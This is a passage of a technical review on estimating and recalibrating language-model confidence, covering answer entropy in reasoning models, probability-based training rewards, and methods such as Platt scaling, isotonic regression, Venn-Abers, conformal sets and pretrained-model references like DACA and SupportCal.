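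The MathVista result is harder to interpret. Masking the answer recovered about a fifth of the loss, but random masking made the ranking worse than chance, so gaps in a calculation evidently do harm by themselves. Compared with random masking, masking the answer helped about as much on MathVista (0.23) as on OK-VQA (0.27). Masking a number also doesn't hide the conclusion if "6 × 4 =" is still there, and a short answer such as "2" can match unrelated numbers. Mentions of the answer probably matter on MathVista too, but the experiment can't separate their effect from damage to the calculation.

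### Differences between models

Answer probability does not collapse in every reasoning model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Among the "yes" answers, the entropy of the answer tokens separated false from true ones with an AUROC of 0.899 for the instruct version of Qwen3-VL 8B and 0.492 for its reasoning version. GLM-4.1V 9B, another reasoning model, kept an AUROC of 0.716. Each reasoning model gave only about 35 false "yes" answers, so their AUROCs are imprecise, but the gap between the two Qwen models is too large to be due to chance.

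The usefulness of answer entropy also depends on the task. On a harder set with optical illusions and edited images, the Qwen reasoning model's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662. The model's reasoning may be less conclusive on hard questions, which would leave some uncertainty in the answer token probabilities.

The cleanest comparison for text uses Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per question in each mode and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Each coefficient shows only what a signal adds to the other five, so the log-probability could still rank answers correctly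 on its own despite its negative coefficient. The result therefore does not establish Althoubi's conclusion that confidence in the answer predicts errors once the model reasons.

Althoubi's other results show limits to agreement between answers as a sign of correctness. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on than with it off. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model. On four other benchmarks, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.869 to 0.805 with reasoning on, and it fell by a similar amount in the 32-billion-parameter model.

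These results don't necessarily contradict the gains that Welch and colleagues found, because that study compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Althoubi probably compared longer reasoning with shorter. Output length predicted correctness in Althoubi's non-reasoning models too, which suggests that these models still wrote out solutions. In both studies, agreement remained a good score for most reasoned answers, but it fails on confident factual errors that the model repeats in every sample.

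### The correct answer as a training reward

Some developers use answer probabilities to train reasoning. They take a question with a known correct answer, have the model write several reasoning traces, and reward each trace by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after that trace. This method doesn't need a program to check the model's own answers. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward becomes worse at separating good reasoning from bad as traces get longer.

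The experiment used eight traces for each of 256 questions, sampled from the base version of Qwen3 4B with a limit of 1,536 tokens. At greater lengths, the gap between rewards for traces that ended in right and wrong answers narrowed, and rewards for the same question varied less.

To explain this, Kao and colleagues start from an identity. For a question $x$, a trace $z$ and the correct answer $y^*$,

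$$\ln P(y^* \mid x, z) = \ln P(z, y^* \mid x) - \ln P(z \mid x)$$

They write each term on the right as an expected value for text of that length plus a residual specific to the trace. For two traces with lengths of $n+s$ and $n$ tokens, the difference in log-reward becomes

$$\ln \frac{P(y^* \mid x, z_1)}{P(y^* \mid x, z_2)} = (W_n - W_{n+s}) + (\rho_1 - \rho_2)$$

Here $W_n$ is the expected entropy of the tokens that follow $n$ tokens of reasoning, taken over the length of the answer, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the residual terms.

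Their proposition assumes that, beyond some length, the average entropy per token never increases, and that for a fixed difference in length $s$, the gap between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ shrinks towards zero as traces grow. If both assumptions hold, then over a wide enough range of lengths, two traces of similar length will almost always receive nearly the same reward.

The second assumption contains most of the conclusion. For two traces of equal length, the $W$ terms cancel and the difference in log-reward is exactly $\rho_1 - \rho_2$, so assuming that this gap vanishes means assuming that the rewards converge. The earlier results that Kao and colleagues cite show only that residuals become small per token. A residual that grows like $\sqrt{n}$ vanishes per token, but its total still grows without limit. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question when the assumption holds.

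The reward also differs from the score that Welch and colleagues studied, which is the probability of the answer the model chose. In the leap-year example, that score is 0.99 for both traces, so it can't distinguish them. But the correct answer, 4, has a probability of 0.99 after the sound trace and at most 0.01 after the faulty one, so the reward distinguishes them almost perfectly. Firm commitment to a conclusion should therefore make the reward more informative, and such commitment can't explain why long traces earn similar rewards.

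Question difficulty may partly explain this. Hard questions tend to produce longer traces, and on a question the model can't solve, every trace may give the correct answer a low probability. The experiment did not control for difficulty, so it does not show that length itself weakens the reward.

### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning often makes the confidence that models write out better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including AUROC. The table shows two of the pairs, with the ordinary model before each arrow.

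| Questions | AUROC, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | Brier, Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | AUROC, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | Brier, GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.137 → 0.120 |
| NonambigQA | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.269 → 0.251 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.806 → 0.842 | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.794 → 0.783 | 0.131 → 0.095 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 0.636 → 0.654 | 0.283 → 0.213 | 0.626 → 0.648 | 0.282 → 0.222 |
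| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.621 → 0.677 | 0.295 → 0.218 | 0.681 → 0.633 | 0.256 → 0.216 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 0.522 → 0.537 | 0.416 → 0.305 | 0.516 → 0.572 | 0.459 → 0.348 |

The Brier score improved every time, but the ranking usually improved only a little and sometimes got worse. On the hardest questions (last row), stated confidence was still nearly useless for ranking, and its Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 you would get by always saying 50%.

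Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what models do while reasoning, such as considering alternatives and revisiting earlier steps. They interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one case the model's answer stayed "Cleisthenes", but its stated confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled him out. Across many questions, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and removing the alternatives and revisions made calibration worse.

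A confidence statement can thus reflect doubts recorded in the reasoning even when the answer is easy to predict, but that depends on how one asks for it. Welch and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was right and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This score's rejection ratio was lower in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B than in the instruct version on all four datasets, falling from 0.473 to 0.291 on MathVista. When a model explains its confidence in writing before it says "yes" or "no", that word follows from the explanation much as an answer follows from its reasoning.

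### Uncertainty along the reasoning

If the model's uncertainty affects which reasoning it writes, the probabilities of the reasoning tokens may reflect it. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked entropy and other measures of uncertainty through each reasoning trace. They summarized each measure by its average early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A classifier trained on these features predicted whether the final answer would be right.

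On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 over five models with up to 8 billion parameters. It reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. But small models often solve such problems in a few hundred tokens, so the first 300 may cover most of a solution. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC was 0.799 for Llama 3.1 8B but between 0.519 and 0.672 for the other four models.

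Singal also found a signal in the reasoning. In the Qwen model whose answer entropy was useless, the average entropy of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.647, and the number of reasoning tokens had a higher one, 0.710. In GLM, the average entropy of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.759, slightly above the 0.716 for answer entropy.

Length is therefore the first baseline for such scores. In Althoubi's experiments, output length predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. The number of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3 8B, but that AUROC fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Length also transfers badly from MATH-500 to other benchmarks, with its AUROC dropping by 0.08 to 0.22.

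The part of a reasoning trace that best predicts errors may depend on how the model fails. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace and on the whole trace, for 23 combinations of model and question set. In 14 cases, an early portion predicted errors better than the whole trace did. They interpret this as a sign that the model had committed to a wrong path early. In the other nine, the whole trace was about as good or better.

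The evidence for stopping early is weak. Thoria and colleagues counted a case as early commitment only if an early portion had beaten the whole trace, so all 14 cases show this by definition. They also chose the best of several portions using the same data, which favors early portions by luck. Even so, the average gain was only 0.013 in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a score picks out errors. Leaving out any text after the final answer mattered more, because that text could swamp the useful signal.

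### Which signal to read

For a model that reasons before it answers, agreement across several complete samples is usually the best measure of uncertainty. On graduate-level science questions, Thoria and colleagues found that agreement among 15 samples had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for token uncertainty in a single trace. Combining the two measures added between 0.026 and 0.045, but there were so few errors that the gains could be due to chance.

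Weighting those samples by the probability of the final answer does not help. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence signals, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of the 280 tests. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

With only one sample, the better uncertainty estimates come from a confidence statement the model writes after its reasoning and from the uncertainty of the reasoning tokens up to the answer. Using the reasoning tokens requires labelled examples from the same kind of task and access to the tokens' probabilities, which in practice usually means an open-weight model.

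Measuring the answer's probability partway through the reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem. According to *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, so a measurement at the end often comes long after that point. But in Welch and colleagues' test on MathVista, confidence rose at a similar rate for right and wrong answers throughout the reasoning, and the two never clearly separated.

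When a question needs little reasoning, a direct answer may be better. On Singal's photographs, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL was right 96.7% of the time on the 63% of questions where its answer entropy was lowest. The reasoning version was right 93.8% of the time on a similar share, which remained after Singal discarded its unclear replies and the answers with the longest reasoning.

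## Recalibrating with few labelled answers or none

A score that ranks a model's answers well becomes a usable probability once someone has estimated how often answers with each score are right. That usually takes labelled answers, which a person or program has already marked right or wrong. A few dozen can be enough, and a better-calibrated model can sometimes replace them. The resulting probabilities are reliable only for questions like the ones used to fit them.

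### From ten margins to ten probabilities

Suppose a model chooses between two options on ten labelled questions, with margins of 1 to 10. Its probabilities run from 73% to 99.995%, but only five of the answers are right. The margins still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80.

Platt scaling turns a margin $m$ into the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(am+b)}}$$

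where $a$ and $b$ are the values that make the ten outcomes most probable, here 0.444 and −2.44. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the margin rises. It starts with 0 for each wrong answer and 1 for each right one, in order of margin, and averages neighbouring values wherever a higher one comes before a lower one. The right answer at margin 3 comes before wrong answers at 4 and 5, for example, so all three get 1/3.

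| Margin | Outcome | Model's probability | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 73.1% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | wrong | 88.1% | 17% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 95.3% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | wrong | 98.2% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 | wrong | 99.3% | 44% | 33% |
| 6 | right | 99.8% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | right | 99.9% | 66% | 67% |
| 8 | wrong | 99.97% | 75% | 67% |
| 9 | right | 99.99% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | right | 99.995% | 88% | 100% |

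If answering is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of being right, a user who trusts the Platt figures should answer only when the margin is above 8.6, which corresponds to a raw probability of 99.98%. Temperature scaling can't bring any of these probabilities below 50%. The best temperature, 12.4, gives 52% at margin 1 and 69% at margin 10, so a user who trusts those figures would never answer.

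Beta calibration fits three numbers to a score $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ln s \,-\, c\ln(1-s) \,+\, b)}}$$

With $a = c$, this is Platt scaling, and otherwise the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1. This extra flexibility matters little for an overconfident model. At a score of 0.99, $\ln s$ is only −0.01, while $\ln(1-s)$ is −4.6, so the first term hardly affects the result.

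Isotonic regression is the most likely of the three to overfit. In the table it gives probabilities of 0% and 100%, each based on only two answers. *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows the consequences on 15 datasets with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Before recalibration, six datasets had what the paper classes as risky confidence profiles. Isotonic regression raised the number to 11, in part by giving wrong predictions very high confidence, while Platt scaling lowered it to three. Ten labels are too few for Platt scaling as well. The standard error of $a$ is about 0.30 here, so the data don't firmly establish that a higher margin is better.

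### How many labels each method needs

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels were needed to recalibrate Laya, a model that makes decisions of set types, such as choosing from a list or giving a score. The target was an average ECE below 65% of the published figure. Temperature scaling reached it with 10 labels for each group of similar decisions, Platt scaling with 20, histogram binning (which gives each range of scores the accuracy observed in that range) with 40, and isotonic regression with 80. Temperature scaling then stopped improving, and Platt scaling overtook it at 40 labels per group. At 320, ECE was 0.078 for temperature scaling and 0.046 for Platt scaling.

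The constant term in Platt scaling is especially useful when most answers are wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recalibrated Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence, fitting each method on half the labelled answers and testing it on the other half. The table gives each method's expected calibration error (ECE).

| Questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
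| PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

If overconfidence accounts for the whole calibration error on PopQA, the model was right at most 43% of the time, and temperature scaling can't lower stated confidence that far when it starts above 50%. On MMLU, where the model was less overconfident, temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling, and histogram binning made calibration worse.

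A similar difference appears in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which tested Qwen3 4B on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems. For the averaged answer-token probability, isotonic regression gave an ECE of 0.077, compared with 0.131 for a single fitted temperature. For the probability of "True", the researchers fitted both of Platt's numbers, and Platt scaling and isotonic regression were almost equal, at 0.092 and 0.091. The choice of method made little difference in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), where replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or histogram binning changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

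A score can have a very low ECE after recalibration and still be useless. Across nine datasets in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt and beta calibration often cut calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but Brier scores stayed high. The original scores probably never separated right answers from wrong ones, so accurate recalibration moved them all close to the average accuracy. The paper instead concludes that recalibration destroyed the scores' ability to discriminate, but a strictly increasing function can't do that because it preserves their order. Platt scaling does reverse the order if $a$ is negative, but in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) it was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task.

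### Llama 3.3 70B before and after

Larger models need recalibration too. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the open-ended questions of AmbigQA. On AmbigQA, 42.6% of the model's answers exactly matched an accepted answer, and its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.543. Those figures imply that the model gave its answers an average probability of about 97%.

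Temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic recalibration all substantially reduced the model's calibration error. For MMLU, the researchers fitted each method on the validation questions and measured it on the test questions. TruthfulQA has no such split, so they repeatedly fitted on nine tenths of the questions and tested on the rest. They also recalibrated the model's stated confidence, which was initially far less well calibrated than its answer probabilities. Part of that error arose because they scored any reply without a readable answer and number as a wrong answer at 100% confidence. No function of the score can separate those replies from correct answers the model gave with 100% confidence.

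After recalibration, fine-tuning the model on 5,000 labelled MMLU-style questions often brought further gains on a measure of how well the scores support decisions. These gains probably came from better ranking or better answers, because recalibration had already corrected the scale of the scores.

### Two fits for every answer

Venn-Abers prediction keeps the flexibility of isotonic regression and shows how far each probability depends on scarce labels. For every new answer, it fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the new answer were wrong and once as if it were right. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example gives a new answer with a margin of 10.5. If that answer is wrong, the top three answers average 2/3, and if it is right, they average 1. The method returns both values, $p_0 = 0.67$ and $p_1 = 1$. A user who needs one number can combine them as

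$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

which gives 75%, a more sensible figure than the 100% from ordinary isotonic regression. With more labels, one extra answer changes the fit less and the two values move closer together.

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied this to Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They fitted the correction to the probability of "Yes" on 20% of 12,697 questions and tested it on the other 10,156. The corrected probabilities had low ECE at almost any sampling temperature, while the uncorrected ones had low ECE only near particular temperatures. AUROC stayed about the same.

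Venn-Abers prediction guarantees that one of its two values is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell which without knowing the answer. The guarantee holds only if the labelled and new questions are exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing their statistical properties. Temperature hardly matters because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, but the method did struggle at temperatures below 1, probably because saturation turned many scores into ties. The test used about 2,500 labels, so it does not show how well the method works with a few dozen.

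### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction makes the same assumption but returns a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It uses the probabilities that the model gave to the right options on $n$ labelled questions, sorted from highest to lowest. For a 90% rate, the cutoff is the probability in position $0.9(n+1)$, with the position rounded up. The set for a new question contains every option whose probability is at least the cutoff.

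With 19 labelled questions, the cutoff is the 18th value. If the new question resembles the others, the value for its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when added to the list, so that option has at least an 18 in 20 (90%) chance of being in the set. The 90% is an average over all questions, and coverage can be higher on easy questions and much lower on hard ones.

Overconfidence alone does no harm, because applying the same increasing function to every probability leaves the sets unchanged. Weak scores do harm by making the sets larger. Suppose a model's first choice among four options is right 60% of the time, and its scores give no other information. For the sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time, they must include the first choice and each of the other three options 75% of the time, an average of 3.25 options. If the scores also perfectly separated right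 first choices from wrong ones, the sets for the right ones could hold a single option, and the average would fall to 1.9.

The token probabilities of Jais, the Arabic model that Mariya tested, carry little information beyond its first choice. If they carried none, its 31% accuracy on four-option questions would require sets of about 3.6 options.

Tied probabilities can make the sets even larger. When an overconfident model is wrong, the probability it gives the right option may round to zero. If that happens on more than about 10% of the labelled questions, the cutoff is zero and every set contains all the options. Including only some of the tied options, chosen at random, makes the sets smaller.

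### Using the pretrained model as a reference

A chat model can be recalibrated without labelled answers by using its pretrained version as a reference. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). Both models answer the same unlabelled questions. DACA then finds the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's, using only the questions on which the two models choose the same option.

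When the models disagree, the pretrained model's confidence is in a different answer from the chat model's. Suppose the pretrained model gives 60% to A and 40% to B, while the chat model chooses B. Raising the temperature moves the chat model's probability for B toward 50% but never below it, so the closest match to 40% is an infinite temperature, which gives 50% to each answer. Enough questions like this make the shared temperature too high and leave the chat model underconfident.

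The paper states that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share. This is true for two options but not always for more. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, derive the exact condition. If $p_k$ are the pretrained model's probabilities for $K$ options and $z_k$ the chat model's logits, the best temperature is finite only if

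$$\sum_k p_k z_k > \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

If the chat model's logits for four answers are 5, 4.9, 0 and 0, and their pretrained probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the average logit is 3.94 when weighted by those probabilities and 2.48 when unweighted. The best temperature is finite because the weighted average is higher, even though the chat model's choice has less than a quarter of the pretrained probability.

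The table gives DACA's results on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects, next to temperature scaling with labels.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, DACA | ECE, labelled | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, DACA | Brier, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.235 | 0.154 | 0.159 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
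| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.126 |

DACA matched the labelled method, but the comparison favoured DACA because each subject had its own temperature, and the labelled method had only a small set of labels to fit each one. The reference model can also come from a different family than the model being recalibrated. With pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070 and its Brier score from 0.216 to 0.148.

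The same paper reports Brier scores for Llama 3.1 8B after each stage of Tulu post-training, with and without recalibration. On medical questions, the uncorrected score rose from 0.237 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.282 after DPO, and stayed there after reinforcement learning. With DACA, the three scores were 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. A single temperature removed all the error added after supervised fine-tuning, so on these questions DPO seems to have made the model's probabilities more extreme without making their ranking worse.

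DACA also gave higher accuracy among answers above fixed confidence thresholds from 0.55 to 0.95, but this is not evidence that it ranks answers better. Lowering every confidence score leaves fewer answers above each threshold, and these already had the highest scores.

Leaving out every disagreement is too strict. The two models disagreed on a median of 29% of medical questions and 47% of mathematics questions in the SupportCal experiments. Adding back about half of these at full weight improved ECE, but adding back nearly all of them reduced the benefit. This suggests that the temperature from agreements alone is slightly too low for the full set of questions.

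SupportCal therefore keeps the questions on which the two models disagree but gives them less weight. If the pretrained model gives its own choice 40% and the chat model's choice 30%, the support is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The method multiplies this by the average support from other pretrained models. If that average is 0.6, the question counts 0.45 times as much as one on which the two models agree. Weighting by the first model's support alone did worse than DACA in all the examples the paper reports, so the other models are needed. The table shows average ECE.

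| Questions | Chat models | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Much of the gain on MathQA came from one model, Yi 1.5 9B, whose ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.113. For two of the others, the gain was 0.001 or less. Averaging a model's probabilities over different orders of the options, which needs no second model, gave an ECE of 0.075 on MathQA but a worse 0.180 on MedMCQA.

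These methods work only if the reference is well calibrated. Pretrained models' answer probabilities are often well calibrated, but their stated confidence is not. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested pretrained models and scored all four options, the models' stated percentages had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52.

### Calibration and accuracy in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore calibration by changing the model itself. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call a model calibratable if its accuracy is below the highest it could reach with zero calibration error. Such a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above that threshold are non-calibratable, and some calibration error must remain. How to find the threshold for a real model is an open problem.

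The threshold can't be a limit on recalibration, because assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy makes ECE zero, however accurate the model is. The distinction makes more sense as a description of fine-tuning, where improving accuracy can worsen calibration and vice versa.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 3,000 labelled questions from three datasets and tested them on 2,000 others from the same datasets. They trained one version only to give the right answer and the other also to predict the text of the question, with a penalty for calibration error.

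| Model | Accuracy: original | Answer only | With question text | ECE: original | Temperature | Answer only | With question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

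Training on the answers alone improved calibration in every model and slightly raised accuracy, which supports the claim that these models could be calibrated. The second version was far more accurate but less well calibrated. Its accuracy gain was largely specific to the training datasets, since accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only 2 to 8 points over the original models. Fitting a Platt function afterwards might have removed much of its remaining ECE, so that error doesn't rule out recalibration.

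### New subjects, prompts and versions

Xiao and colleagues also used ARC-Challenge to test temperatures fitted on other questions, applying those from the three training datasets unchanged.

| Model | ECE, same datasets | Share removed | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 → 0.113 | 42% | 0.121 → 0.068 | 44% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 58% | 0.085 → 0.022 | 74% |
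| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 57% | 0.133 → 0.116 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 60% | 0.132 → 0.099 | 25% |

The temperature kept its full benefit when transferred for Llama and Vicuna, but lost more than half of it for Mistral and nearly four fifths for Olmo. Expected calibration error (ECE) never rose above its uncorrected level.

A change in accuracy alone can spoil a recalibration, even if the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are distributed as before. In the ten-answer example, half the answers were right, and a margin of 9 meant an 83% chance of being right. If 80% of answers in a new subject are right, the odds at every margin are four times as high, and the same margin means a 95% chance. If only 20% are right, it means a 54% chance. Changing the constant in Platt scaling corrects this, and a small labelled sample from the new subject gives a rough estimate of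 the new accuracy.

Conformal sets lose coverage in the same way. The sets averaging 3.25 options came from a model that was right 60% of the time, and they contained the right option 90% of the time. If the model's accuracy fell to 40% and it built its sets as before, they would contain the right option 85% of the time.

The best temperature also depends on how a program reads the probabilities. In Giovannotti and Gammerman's test, the best temperature for Llama 2 was about 1.8 when they took the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the full vocabulary, and about 33 when they normalized over those two tokens alone. A new version of a model can need a new fit. On medical questions, the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.251 after DPO, so a temperature fitted before DPO would probably leave the model overconfident afterward.

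Separately trained confidence predictors have similar trouble. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes and a second language model to predict success on mathematics problems, but the calibration gains did not consistently carry over to programming and factual questions. Training the model itself to state its confidence before answering worked better. After training on mathematics alone, the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.
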